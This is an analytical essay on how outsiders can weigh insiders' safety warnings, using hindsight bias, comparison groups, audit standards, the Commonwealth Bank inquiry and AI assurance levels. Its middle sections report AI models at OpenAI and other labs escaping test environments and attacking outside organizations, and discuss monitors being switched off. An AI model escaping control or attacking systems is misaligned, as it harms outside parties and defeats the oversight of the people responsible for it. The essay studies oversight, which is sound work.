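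The second premise is hard to judge, because people who lose an argument often feel ignored. Managers who consider an objection and reject it for a stated reason have not ignored it, even if they are wrong. An insider can make the premise checkable by showing that nobody answered the objection, or that the answer addressed the deadline and not the danger.

### Hindsight bias

Accident investigators know the outcome, which makes it look more predictable than it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured this effect in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). He gave people a short account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814 and asked them to estimate the probability of four possible outcomes. People who did not know the result gave a British victory an average probability of 34 percent, while those told that the British had won gave it 57 percent. People told that the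 Gurkhas had won gave that outcome 38 percent, compared with 21 percent among those who did not know the result. In a further experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as if they had not known the result, and the bias remained.

Hindsight also affected the *Columbia* board. In one chapter of its report, the board wrote that the October 2002 foam strike was, "in retrospect", a strong signal that engineers had ignored. In the next, it described foam strikes in general as a weak signal that NASA had overlooked because problems with the engines and boosters seemed more urgent. One strike can be more alarming than most, but the second description is probably closer to how the problem looked at the time.

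The booster engineers objected before the launch, and NASA postponed the foam study, so hindsight bias does not make the first premise false. Knowing the outcome mainly distorts judgements about how unreasonable those decisions were. It also affects which documents people look for, since any large organization has many recorded concerns that nobody rereads unless one proves correct.

### The missing comparison group

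Even an investigator with no hindsight bias would see mostly organizations that had accidents. To get from the first two premises to the conclusion, an outsider also needs to know how common the signs are in organizations that haven't had accidents, because nobody can calculate a likelihood ratio without that.

Suppose that 90 percent of organizations that have a serious accident in a given year showed two warning signs beforehand, and that the average risk of such an accident is 2 percent a year. If 30 percent of other organizations also show both signs, the signs are three times as common before accidents, and an organization with both has a risk of about 6 percent. If 85 percent of the others show them, the signs are barely more common before accidents, and the risk stays at about 2 percent. Enough accident reports could establish the 90 percent figure beyond doubt, but they would not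 show how common the signs are in organizations that don't have accidents.

NASA itself belongs partly in the comparison group, because it landed shuttles safely for a decade despite the habits that the board condemned. Its staff were already accepting foam damage as a tolerable risk in 1992, and it flew 87 missions between its return to flight in 1988 and the loss of *Columbia*.

The board did look at organizations with better safety records. It found that the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme encouraged minority opinions, kept safety decisions away from managers responsible for budgets and schedules, and had run reactors for more than 5,500 reactor-years without an accident. This is evidence that not every organization shows these signs. But the board picked its three examples because they were successful, and its selection could not have included an organization that had NASA's habits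 but no accidents.

Missing pictures also nearly led the board to see a trend in foam losses that NASA should have noticed. Five of the seven known ramp losses had happened on *Columbia*, which flew only 28 of the 113 missions. Investigators then realized that there were pictures of the ramp from 26 of *Columbia*'s 28 flights but only 47 of the other shuttles' 85. If foam came off at random, the chance that at least five of the seven losses would fall on *Columbia* is about 1 percent counting every flight, and about 5 percent counting only the flights with pictures. Even 5 percent is not very suspicious, because the board could have been just as struck by a cluster on any of the other four shuttles.

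### Three ways to strengthen the argument

Near misses help because they are far more common than accidents. The *Challenger* commission showed that comparing them with uneventful cases can reveal a pattern. Before the launch, the discussion concentrated on earlier flights with damaged O-rings. Damage had occurred in both cool and warm weather, so temperature did not seem to matter much. When the commission added the flights without damage, it found that O-rings had been damaged on all four flights with joint temperatures of 63°F (17°C) or below, but on only three of the 20 warmer ones. An employee's record of launches therefore needs to include the uneventful ones.

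Comparisons across sites supply the missing group directly. *Organization and Safety in Nuclear Power Plants*, a 1990 study for the NRC by Marcus, Nichols and colleagues, compared American plants on five indicators, including emergency shutdowns and failures of safety systems. Safety had no clear relationship with how many hours a plant ran or how often it was out of service. It did have one with the utility's finances and with its record of recognizing and correcting problems after reporting them. The researchers urged caution because the study was limited, and running a reactor for more hours is not the same as rushing. Still, the result suggests that evidence that a company fails to act on known problems is more useful than evidence that it works its equipment hard.

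Surveys can show how widespread a complaint is. A Norwegian survey asked offshore workers across the industry whether production took priority over health and safety in practice. Skjerve used the answers of 7,207 workers to study when people step in to stop dangerous work. The same data could show how many platforms with no history of blowouts have staff who complain about production pressure.

The remaining remedy is to use warnings recorded before the outcome. NASA had received several. In 1990 the General Accounting Office, which audits the US government for Congress, reported that NASA had no independent and effective safety organization. In 1999 an assessment team warned that the shuttle programme was using past success to justify greater risks, which is almost exactly what the *Columbia* board concluded four years later. Hindsight can't have influenced the 1999 team. But an advisory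 panel had reported in 1996 that efforts to streamline the programme had not created unacceptable risks, and a fair account of what reviewers foresaw has to include that report too.

### The OpenAI e-mails

In September 2026 the New York Times reported on a warning of this kind at OpenAI. According to the part of the article that Business Standard republished as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), two employees e-mailed top executives that they were worried nobody was properly monitoring the company's newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said the company added no further precautions. Months after the warning, OpenAI models escaped from their test environment and attacked Hugging Face and other organizations.

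In 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026), a Chinese account of the article, OpenAI spokesperson Pusateri replied that the company takes every safety report and concern seriously and has internal channels for raising them. He added that OpenAI was improving its safety practices but recognized that it needed to move faster, and that it had slowed some of its AI development. As 凤凰网 relays it, the reply does not address the two e-mails or the executives' response to them. Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) had reported in August that the company paused some training after the attack. The pause is evidence that OpenAI responded to the attack, but not that it had responded to the warning.

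A dated e-mail is better evidence than a memory because someone who has written down a specific fear can't adjust it later to fit what happened. *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report republished by AsiaOne, provides a contrast. When OpenAI disclosed in October that it had found a recording device in an executive conference room, a number of former employees said they were not surprised. They may have been right to expect something like it, but people say this after almost any event, and Fischhoff's experiments suggest that many of them sincerely believe it. The former employees had largely complained that too many people could read too much of the company's code and research, which is a rather different failure from a hidden microphone.

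Unlike a recollection, the e-mails the Times saw also prove what the executives knew and how they answered. Their reply is the most damaging part because it was about the release date. If they had written that the existing monitoring was good enough, and explained why, the exchange would look like an ordinary disagreement between experts. The claim that the company took no extra precautions still depends on the two employees' accounts, and OpenAI could refute it with a dated record of any change it made.

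It is less certain how well the two employees' warning matched the event. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's later review found earlier cases of unauthorized internet access that nobody had detected at the time, which fits a complaint about poor monitoring. But Casar (2026), a member of Congress, wrote to OpenAI that its security systems had flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and 5 July, and that the tests continued both times. If so, some of the monitoring worked and people failed to act on it, which may be worse for the company but is not quite what the employees had warned about. Casar also complained that OpenAI had neither confirmed nor denied reports that monitoring systems were disconnected during earlier tests. Records of those tests would show whether the employees had identified the right weakness.

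### Warnings that came to nothing

The Times found two employees whose warning seemed to come true, but readers do not know how many other warnings OpenAI staff sent about tests that then passed without trouble. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company runs 200 tests in a year, models escape in four of them, and staff had warned about three of those four. If staff also warned about 20 of the 196 uneventful tests, a warning was about seven times as likely before an escape as before an uneventful test, and executives should have taken it very seriously. If they instead warned about 147 of the 196, they warned about three-quarters of the tests whether or not a model escaped, so a warning would not help predict which tests will end in an escape.

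Warnings at OpenAI appear to have been frequent. The two employees said that colleagues had raised concerns about testing for months, and AsiaOne's sources described complaints about security from before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. According to the Sun Journal, some members of the safety team felt pressure in the spring of 2024 to rush a new testing protocol so that the company could release GPT-4 Omni in May. The launch went ahead, and the feared catastrophe did not follow. That case belongs in the comparison group, and anyone who cites the 2026 e-mails should also mention it.

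But a large number of unfulfilled warnings could still help the insiders' case. The two employees said that each time staff raised a problem, the company either ignored it or acted too slowly. Suppose a log showed that 50 warnings of very different quality all received the same answer about the release date. Even if none of the 50 problems led to an accident, those answers would be good evidence of the company's priorities and of executives' failure to examine the content of the warnings.

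A log of staff warnings would need careful sorting. When managers act on a warning and nothing goes wrong, the warning looks like a false alarm, although the response may have prevented an accident. Only warnings that the company ignored without an accident following can show how often staff worry needlessly, and even some of those may have identified a real danger that the company escaped by luck.

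Google, Meta and Anthropic have disclosed that their models also escaped from test environments and attacked outside systems without the companies' knowledge. If staff there sent similar warnings and got similar answers, the e-mails may point to a problem with the whole industry. If those companies had monitored their tests well and their models escaped anyway, that would support Perrow's explanation, because carefulness would have made less difference than the insiders supposed. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI had the most known cases of worrying behaviour, including about a dozen in which its systems broke into other organizations or tried to. A more careless company would probably have a higher count, but so would one that runs more tests or discloses more of what it finds, so an outsider would need to know how many tests each company ran.

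## How auditors report a weakness that has not yet caused harm

A financial auditor can report that a company's internal controls are inadequate even if its accounts contain no errors. These controls are the procedures meant to prevent or catch mistakes and fraud in the accounts, such as having a second person approve large payments. In the United States, most large listed companies must have an auditor examine them every year. Auditors have therefore had to work out how to prove that something could go wrong, and an insider with a diffuse concern has to do the same.

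### What counts as evidence

The American rules come from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Under the PCAOB's *AS 1105*, an auditor must have evidence that is sufficient (there is enough of it) and appropriate (it is relevant and reliable). Auditors can't make up for poor evidence by collecting more of the same kind.

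*ISA (UK) 500* (FRC, 2020), the British version of the international standard on audit evidence, illustrates relevance with the example of an auditor who suspects that a company is hiding debts to its suppliers. Checking the recorded debts won't reveal the missing ones, so the auditor has to start from other records, such as unpaid invoices or payments made after the end of the year. In the same way, an AI company's incident log can't show whether staff recorded every incident. An investigator would need to start from another source, such as the monitoring system's alerts, and check whether each one reached the log. The IAASB (2026), which writes the international standards, has proposed stronger requirements for judging the relevance and reliability of evidence, and is taking comments until 15 December.

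As a general rule in both standards, evidence from a knowledgeable source outside the company is more reliable than evidence from inside it, and what auditors see for themselves is more reliable than what somebody tells them. The British text adds that a written record made at a meeting is more reliable than a later oral account. For tests of controls, the PCAOB's *AS 2201* ranks the methods from weakest to strongest: asking people, watching them work, inspecting documents, and independently carrying out the control again.

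Management's assurance ranks last as evidence because managers who believe their controls work will say so whether or not they are right, so it barely changes the odds that the controls work. Minutes and dated e-mails are harder to distort afterwards. Watching people work is better than asking them, but an auditor sees only one occasion, and people may be more careful when watched.

An insider's account is also only one person's word, but it is stronger evidence when it describes a failure than when it says nothing is wrong. The FRC accepts that asking people may produce evidence of an error, although it is ordinarily not enough to show that there are none. Similarly, the PCAOB lets auditors conclude that a control is ineffective on less evidence than they need to conclude that it works.

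A simple calculation supports this asymmetry. Suppose staff skip a sound safeguard 1 percent of the time and an unsound one 20 percent of the time, and an auditor checks one occasion at random. If staff skipped the safeguard, the likelihood ratio in favour of "unsound" is 20. If they carried it out, the ratio is 0.80/0.99, or about 0.81. The auditor would need to find about 14 occasions when staff carried out the safeguard to offset a single occasion when they skipped it.

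This works only if the auditor chose the occasion at random. The PCAOB does not let auditors draw conclusions about all of a company's transactions from a few they picked for looking suspicious. Similarly, an insider who remembers one launch because staff skipped a test can't draw conclusions about all launches from it, unless there is also a record of the uneventful ones.

### From a control deficiency to a material weakness

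A control deficiency exists when a flaw in a control's design or operation means that staff doing their normal work could fail to prevent or detect an error in time. The design is deficient if a necessary control is missing or wouldn't work even if everyone followed it. The operation is deficient if people don't follow the control, or if the person responsible lacks the authority or competence to carry it out. By analogy, an AI company would have a deficiency if its safety reviewers were supposed to stop unsafe launches but had no authority to delay one. David Robinson's point about his colleagues' inexperience with aircraft and reactors is partly a claim about competence, which auditors are used to testing.

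The PCAOB has three levels of severity:

| Level | Test | Whom the auditor tells |
|---|---|---|
| Control deficiency | Staff may fail to prevent or detect an error in time | Management |
| Significant deficiency | Less severe than a material weakness, but important enough to merit the attention of those who oversee the company's financial reporting | The board's audit committee |
| Material weakness | There is a reasonable possibility that the controls will miss a material error | Management, the audit committee and, through an adverse opinion, the public |

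An error is material if it would matter to a reasonable investor. Auditors often start with a rule of thumb, such as 5 percent of pre-tax profit, then consider whether a smaller error might matter for some other reason.

The severity of a weakness depends on how likely the controls are to fail and how large the resulting error could be. It "does not depend on whether a misstatement actually has occurred". Auditors have to test the control itself and may not infer that it works because they found no errors in the accounts. A company accused of being unsafe often replies that nothing has gone wrong, but an auditor could not accept that answer.

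A better reply is that another safeguard would catch the problem. Auditors must take such compensating controls into account, but only if the controls are precise enough to catch a material error. An insider who reports a weak safeguard will therefore be more persuasive after checking whether other safeguards would catch what it misses.

"Reasonable possibility" means the chance is more than remote, and auditors don't have to put a percentage on it. Two competent auditors can disagree about a borderline case, as two safety-culture assessors can. But each auditor has to say which error could occur and how it would get past the controls, so the company knows what it has to disprove.

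### Combining small deficiencies

Several minor deficiencies can add up to a material weakness if they affect the same part of the accounts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a manufacturer issues four wrong invoices a year, each large enough to make its accounts materially wrong. A clerk, a supervisor and the finance department each check every invoice. A sound check misses 5 percent of wrong invoices and a weak one misses 50 percent. If the checks fail independently, the chance that a wrong invoice gets past all three is the product of their failure rates. With three weak checks, the chance that at least one of the four gets through in a year is

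$$1 - (1 - 0.5^3)^4 \approx 0.41$$

| Condition of the checks | Chance that one wrong invoice gets through | Chance that at least one gets through in a year |
|---|---|---|
| All sound | 0.01% | 0.05% |
| One weak | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Two weak | 1.25% | 5% |
| All weak | 12.5% | 41% |
| All skipped together, half the time | 50% | 94% |

An auditor who considered each weak check separately would see a risk of half a percent and might call it minor, because the other two checks would probably catch the error. Together, the three are clearly a material weakness.

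The last row is the most relevant to concerns about haste. In this scenario, everyone skips all three checks in the rush before a deadline, half the invoices go out during these rushes, and the checks are sound the rest of the time. Each check looks about as weak individually as in the row above, but the risk is more than twice as high because the same pressure disables all three at once. A culture of haste could also make several layers of protection at an AI company fail together, and an investigator who tested each layer separately might not notice.

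Even with three weak checks, the company would avoid a material error in 59 percent of years. An outsider who thought it equally likely that all the checks were sound or all were weak should therefore lower the probability that they are weak only from 50 to 37 percent after a year without a material error.

When auditors assess several deficiencies together, they ask whether these could let the same error through. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission instead counts findings that share a broad cause. The auditors' approach requires more judgement, but it makes them less likely to be misled by deficiencies that cluster by chance. An insider who can show that three safeguards against the theft of a model are all failing may therefore have a stronger case than one with 20 unrelated complaints.

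### Culture as the "control environment"

The closest concept to safety culture in auditing is the control environment. COSO, a private American body whose control framework many companies use, defines it as the standards, processes and structures on which the rest of a company's controls depend. It includes the "tone at the top", which is how seriously directors and senior managers treat controls and what conduct they expect. The PCAOB's *AS 2110* requires auditors to assess whether management's philosophy and operating style promote effective controls, whether top managers have sound ethical values, and whether the board fulfils its oversight role.

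The PCAOB concedes that there may be no documents showing management's philosophy. Auditors therefore look for circumstances that would tempt people to cheat or cut corners. They read executives' employment contracts and find out which targets determine bonuses. *AS 2401*, the PCAOB's standard on fraud, lists many warning signs, including excessive pressure to meet financial targets, a need to raise money to stay competitive, and a failure to correct known weaknesses promptly. It also lists unreasonable deadlines for the auditor and limits on whom the auditor may talk to.

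Many honest companies have several of these signs. Any leading AI company is growing fast, raising money and competing hard, however careful it is. Auditors treat the signs as evidence of higher risk and respond by testing more, not by accusing anyone. Similarly, a complaint that everyone is rushing could give a regulator good reason to examine the test records for the last few launches.

Auditors also check managers' judgements for bias by comparing last year's estimates, such as how many customers would fail to pay, with what happened. One wrong estimate proves little, but a series of errors that all make the company look better suggests bias. An AI regulator could compare a company's risk assessments before each launch with the problems that appeared afterwards. If the company had underestimated the problems nine times out of ten, the regulator would have reason to ask for an explanation,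 even if none of the problems was serious.

### The Commonwealth Bank inquiry

An inquiry into Australia's largest bank shows how investigators can support public findings about culture with documents. In August 2017 the banking regulator, APRA, announced an inquiry into the Commonwealth Bank after a series of scandals, the latest being a lawsuit over repeated breaches of the law by AUSTRAC, the agency that polices money laundering. Laker, Broadbent and Samuel (2018) had a little over six months for the *Prudential Inquiry into the Commonwealth Bank of Australia*, and drew on interviews with directors and staff at different levels, a staff survey, internal audit reports, and the papers and minutes of the board and its committees.

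Laker and colleagues found that financial success had "dulled the senses" of the bank. They said the bank was complacent, reacted to problems instead of anticipating them, and was slow to learn from its own mistakes or anyone else's. They also said its staff trusted one another and valued consensus so much that they criticized too little. They contrasted the bank's "chronic ease" with the "chronic unease" that they said had helped to produce good safety cultures in other industries.

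The best evidence of complacency concerns the bank's controls against money laundering. Its internal auditors gave these controls their worst rating, "Red", in 2013, 2015 and 2016. In the second report, they complained that an issue from the first had not progressed because of "a lack of ownership". In the third, they found that significant issues from both earlier reports were still unaddressed. Members of the board's audit committee did not routinely receive the Red reports or ask for them, and relied on summaries instead. The committee did not require timely follow-up, and managers responsible for the problems did not normally have to appear before it. In interviews, directors and executives helped to explain this by describing a somewhat "intimidating" environment in which confident, optimistic executives were hard to challenge.

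The three Red reports predate AUSTRAC's lawsuit, so hindsight can't have influenced them. The audit reports, the committee's practices and the interviews are also unlikely to be wrong in the same way. Together they leave little doubt that the bank knew about serious weaknesses for years and did not fix them.

The claim that culture was the underlying reason is less certain. Replacing the controls of a very large bank is difficult, and even a diligent management might have missed deadlines. The complaint about ownership counts against that explanation, as does the panel's observation that other banks make managers answer to the audit committee for such reports. But APRA had asked the panel how governance, culture and accountability contributed to the scandals, and so had assumed that they did. A similar inquiry at a bank without scandals would have helped show how unusual these habits were.

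The findings had consequences that a resignation letter rarely has. Bloomberg's *Commonwealth Bank's Success ‘Dulled Senses,’ APRA Inquiry Finds* (2018) reported that APRA added A$1 billion to the bank's minimum capital requirement. APRA (2018) also accepted a legally enforceable undertaking from the bank. The Commonwealth Bank (2018) explained that the undertaking committed it to a plan with a timeline and a named executive responsible for each action, and that an independent reviewer would report to APRA every three months. Three years later, the Commonwealth Bank (2021) announced that it had completed the plan. Its chief executive, Matt Comyn, acknowledged that the bank still had to show that the changes would last.

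For an insider at an AI company, the equivalent of the Red reports would be a safety problem that staff had reported more than once while the deadline for fixing it kept getting later.

### How well reported weaknesses predict trouble

In *Internal Control Weaknesses and Financial Reporting Fraud*, Donelson, Ege and McInnis (2017) found that American companies whose auditors had reported material weaknesses in their controls were significantly more likely than other companies to be later exposed for fraud. In nearly 30 percent of the fraud cases, the auditor had issued an adverse opinion on the company's controls before the fraud came to light.

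Converting this into a likelihood ratio also requires the share of other companies that received adverse opinions. If that share was 10 percent, a figure chosen for illustration, the ratio was about 3 for an adverse opinion and about 0.78 for a clean one. Suppose 1 percent of companies are hiding a fraud that will later be exposed. An adverse opinion would then be a useful warning, raising the probability of such a fraud to about 3 percent, but a clean opinion would offer hardly any reassurance, lowering it only to 0.8 percent.

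The study could measure only frauds that somebody discovered. An adverse opinion may attract journalists and regulators, who then discover frauds they would otherwise have missed. This would make the opinion look more predictive than it is.

The association came mainly from weaknesses affecting the whole company, such as a poor control environment, and not from those confined to particular accounts. Weak controls may give dishonest managers an opportunity, or they may be a sign of managers who don't care much about accurate reporting. Either way, the more useful warning came from general weaknesses, the kind outsiders tend to dismiss as vague.

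In *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, Rice and Weber (2012) studied companies that had corrected their published accounts and whose original errors were linked to weak controls. SOX 404 reporting is meant to warn investors of such weaknesses, but only about a third of these companies had disclosed them while the accounts were still wrong, and the proportion fell over time.

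That probably makes the system look somewhat worse than it is, because companies that reported a weakness and fixed it before it caused an error were not in the sample. Hindsight may also have affected the classification, because the PCAOB treats the correction of a material error in past accounts as an indicator of a material weakness. A company that has just made such a correction will find it hard to argue that its controls were sound. Even so, financial auditors have decades of practice and a legal right to do this work, so outsiders should not expect a new profession of AI auditors to miss fewer weaknesses.

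### What an AI company's safety framework can supply

Financial auditors have agreed criteria, a measure of materiality and legal access to a company's records. Several AI companies publish safety frameworks similar to OpenAI's preparedness framework. These frameworks can supply usable criteria and a rough idea of materiality, but not legal access to records.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that auditors judge AI companies against their own safety policies, as well as regulations and industry best practice. The criteria drawn from a company's policy are the promises it contains, such as running certain tests before a release or tightening security once a model reaches a certain level of ability. Many complaints about haste could be checked this way. If a company has promised to finish its tests before it decides to launch, an auditor can compare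 the dates. But if it has promised only "appropriate" testing, almost any schedule will comply. A numerical promise, like OpenAI's pledge of computing power to its Superalignment team, leaves less room to dispute whether the company kept it.

The biggest problem with these criteria is that companies write their own. A company can't change accounting rules when it has a bad year, but it can change its safety framework shortly before a launch that would have violated it. An auditor should apply the version in force when the company made the decision, and report any later change that weakened the promise. A company can also avoid failing an audit by promising very little. An auditor who checked only promises would then rate a careless company with a vague framework above a careful one that missed an ambitious target.

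Some frameworks come close to defining materiality. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. That is a threshold for the size of a harm, but an auditor also needs one for its probability. The accounting test would be far too lenient here, because auditors would probably call a 1 in 200 chance of a material error remote, while few regulators would tolerate a 1 in 200 annual chance of thousands of deaths.

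Auditors also find it harder to judge how far an AI safeguard reduces the risk. By repeating a check on an invoice, an auditor can find out whether the invoice was right. Repeating a test for dangerous abilities can confirm that the company reported the result correctly, but the auditor may not know whether the test would have revealed a dangerous ability if the model had one. An auditor of an AI company could therefore report with some confidence that staff skipped a test, but with much less confidence that the tests they ran were good enough.

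An auditor's access has to come from a law, a contract or the company's continuing goodwill. If a company restricts the scope of an audit of its controls, the PCAOB requires the financial auditor to withdraw or decline to give an opinion. The FRC says a refusal to provide information can itself be evidence. An AI company might refuse for an innocent reason, such as protecting a model from thieves, so a refusal is better evidence if the auditor has offered to read the records on the company's premises. AI auditors could adopt the PCAOB's rule immediately. Brundage and colleagues take a more graduated approach, with four assurance levels that show readers how far the auditor had to rely on the company's word.

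### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

Companies normally pay their own auditors, who may lose a client by reporting a weakness. The pressure can be less direct than a threat. The SEC's *The Auditor’s Responsibility for Fraud Detection* warns that tight deadlines, pressure on fees and the wish for good client-satisfaction ratings can distract auditors from the risk of fraud.

In Rice and Weber's study, companies with an existing weakness were less likely to disclose it if they paid their auditor more for services other than the audit, and more likely to disclose it if the auditor had put in more effort or was new. This doesn't prove that the fees led auditors to keep quiet, since companies that buy a lot of these other services may differ from others in ways that also make weaknesses harder to find.

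An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat provides stronger evidence. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms in India* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan studied factories that had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. Under this system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. The researchers randomly selected some factories for a different system, which assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and checked some of their readings. Auditors then reported much more truthfully, and the factories reduced their pollution. Because the researchers made these changes together, the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid the auditors.

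American law lets companies pay their own auditors but tries to limit their influence over them. The audit committee hires the auditor, auditors may not sell many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and the PCAOB inspects their work. Brundage and colleagues want an equivalent of the PCAOB for AI auditors, as well as disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods before people move between auditing and industry jobs, and urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. Several of them work for organizations that evaluate AI models, which might gain from a larger market for audits. But the restrictions would also apply to those organizations, so this part of the proposal is hard to dismiss as self-interest.

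When a company pays its auditor, the conflict of interest makes clean reports less credible, but not adverse ones. Suppose an independent auditor would report a serious weakness at 60 percent of unsafe companies and, mistakenly, at 10 percent of safe ones. An adverse report is then 6 times as likely at an unsafe company as at a safe one, and a clean report is 0.44 times as likely. If auditors paid by the company suppress half of all adverse reports, the figures fall to 30 and 5 percent. The ratio for an adverse report is still 6, but the ratio for a clean one rises to 0.74, which makes it much weaker evidence of safety. If the auditors suppress doubtful adverse reports first, the remaining ones are more credible than before. A regulator could therefore act on an adverse report from an auditor the company had paid, but should choose and pay for its own auditor before relying on a clean one.

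## What outside auditors and raters can see inside AI companies

In the autumn of 2026, outside evaluators began working inside Anthropic and OpenAI, and six AI companies agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. These outsiders can see things that journalists and most regulators can't. But the companies have mostly asked them to study models. An insider with a diffuse concern is usually worried about how the company treats safety, which tests of a model may not reveal.

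### How a sound finding about a model can mislead

An auditor can be right about a model and still give readers a false impression of the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, in which someone evaluates one component, or a simplified version of a system, and treats the result as if it described the whole organization.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an auditor tests a model while a monitoring system watches it, and correctly finds that it breaks out of its test environment in 1 of every 1,000 runs. Without the monitoring it breaks out in 1 of every 20. Staff who are behind schedule switch the monitoring off for a tenth of their runs. The true rate across the company is

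$$0.9 \times 0.001 + 0.1 \times 0.05 = 0.0059$$

That is about 1 in 170, nearly six times the rate in the auditor's report. More tests of the same kind would not reveal the difference. The auditor would need to find out who can switch the monitoring off and how often they do it, by reading the records or talking to the staff. The example is plausible, given the unconfirmed reports of disconnected monitoring at OpenAI.

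Brundage and colleagues argue that risk comes from the interaction of digital systems, computing hardware and governance, and that a model can do harm even if the company never releases it. For example, the OpenAI model that attacked Hugging Face was unreleased. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine how a company uses its models internally, protects its information and makes decisions about safety.

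Insiders can also make abstraction errors by mistaking a part for the whole. For example, an engineer might see one team skip a test and conclude that the whole company is reckless. An auditor with access to other teams' launches could check whether the engineer was right.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. The last column of the table applies each level to a complaint about haste.

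| Level | Readiness in January 2026 | What the auditor can do | What an outsider could learn about haste |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best current practice, recommended as a baseline for all frontier AI | Assess mainly one system, relying heavily on information from the company | What the company says its process is |
| AAL-2 | A near-term goal for the most advanced companies | See more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and assess the company more broadly | Whether the company's records match its description |
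| AAL-3 | Not yet feasible | Take still less for granted about the company's systems and processes | Whether important records are missing |
| AAL-4 | Not yet feasible | Rule out any deception large enough to matter | Whether anyone falsified the records |

An auditor at AAL-1 who hears that every launch gets a careful review can do little more than repeat the claim. The report might be accurate about the model but contain almost nothing about whether the reviewers had enough time.

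AAL-2 is much more useful to someone with a diffuse concern. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have access to governance records, staff interviews and figures on how a company allocates its computing power, with more access at higher levels of assurance. To check a complaint about haste, an auditor could compare the dates on a release checklist with the date of the launch decision, then read the log of concerns staff had escalated. Separate interviews with engineers, security staff and product managers would help show whether the records were complete.

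The two highest levels are meant for a company that might be trying to deceive its auditor. At AAL-4, for example, the auditor would have to be confident that the company wasn't hiding a model and that nobody had rewritten the logs. Brundage and colleagues thought this wasn't technically or organizationally possible at the time, and recommended research and early trials.

Most diffuse concerns don't require that much. People who are rushing aren't necessarily hiding it, and may record their decisions honestly because they think them reasonable. NASA and the Commonwealth Bank kept the documents that investigators later used against them. AAL-2 would be less reliable at a company where staff were too afraid to speak or write openly, or where managers had months to tidy up before the auditor arrived.

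An audit can also go out of date within days, for example when a company changes its model. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds and to withdraw the finding when those conditions no longer apply. They suggest automated monitoring for fast-changing software, extra reviews after releases and serious incidents, and periodic deep reviews for things that change more slowly, such as governance and safety culture. But culture may sometimes change quickly, so auditors might reasonably treat a wave of departures, like OpenAI's in 2024, as a reason for an extra review.

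### Ratings based on published documents

Raters who use only published documents need no permission from companies and can compare many of them by the same criteria. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety frameworks of 12 AI companies on 65 criteria, many adapted from aviation, nuclear power and other hazardous industries. Overall scores ranged from 8 percent (Cohere) to 34 percent (Anthropic), with a median of 18 percent.

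The risk governance scores are the most relevant to culture. This category covers who makes decisions, who can challenge them, internal audits, board oversight, risk culture and transparency. The median score was 20 percent, and seven of the 12 companies scored zero for the role of internal audit. Only Anthropic described in detail a senior executive responsible for risk, and it scored 75 percent on that criterion. The median on that criterion was zero. Cohere, last overall, scored 25 percent for mentioning a related role.

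Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company would score 54 percent overall and 75 percent for governance if it adopted the best practice of any of the 12 companies on every criterion. They concluded that companies could do much better without inventing anything new. That seems right for governance, where other industries have plenty of examples to copy. But the figures are probably a little too high, because scoring involves judgement and some of the highest scores will reflect lenient marking as well as good practice.

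The study also shows that many of these frameworks would be hard to use as audit criteria. Companies often promised to act "as appropriate", or said they might consider a major step such as pausing development, without making clear who could order it. Several measured risk relative to their competitors, so the whole industry could lower its standards together. Some had weakened their promises without a clear justification, and without a log of changes, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible revision from a retreat.

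### Why a policy score does not measure practice

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that companies may not do what their frameworks promise, and that the scores reflect whether a commitment is present, not how good it is. These limits matter especially for a "speak-up culture", in which staff raise concerns without fear. A framework can show whether the company promises a reporting channel and forbids retaliation. But Boeing had policies on both, and the expert panel found that many employees didn't know about them.

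Suppose that 80 percent of companies where staff speak freely promise in writing to protect critics, and that 60 percent of companies where staff are afraid make the same promise. The promise is only 1.33 times as likely at a company where staff speak freely as at one where they are afraid. A missing promise is more informative, because it is twice as likely at a company where staff are afraid. Now suppose that a published ranking persuades nearly every company to add the promise, which takes only a paragraph. The promise becomes about equally likely at both kinds of company, so outsiders learn almost nothing from it, even though scores have risen.

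According to Stelling and colleagues, California's SB-53 requires large frontier developers to publish their frameworks, and a company that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. A company could respond by keeping the promises in its framework more carefully or by making fewer of them. Raters could detect a drop in promises by comparing successive versions of the framework.

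Some ratings cover more than frameworks. The AI Safety Index, published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, has 33 indicators in six areas, according to Stelling and colleagues. A broader index is better suited to assessing whistleblowing, because a company may put its rules for reporting concerns in a policy separate from its framework. But raters can't assess a rule they don't know exists. Someone who rated OpenAI from its public documents in early 2024 would have missed its secret exit agreement, the strongest evidence about how it treated critics.

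Ratings are still useful to an insider who wants to show that a company is unusual. Accident investigators seldom have a comparison group, but these ratings cover 12 companies assessed in the same way. Stelling and colleagues also give a quotation and their reasoning for each score, so an insider can look up what an employer promised and compare it with what happened.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

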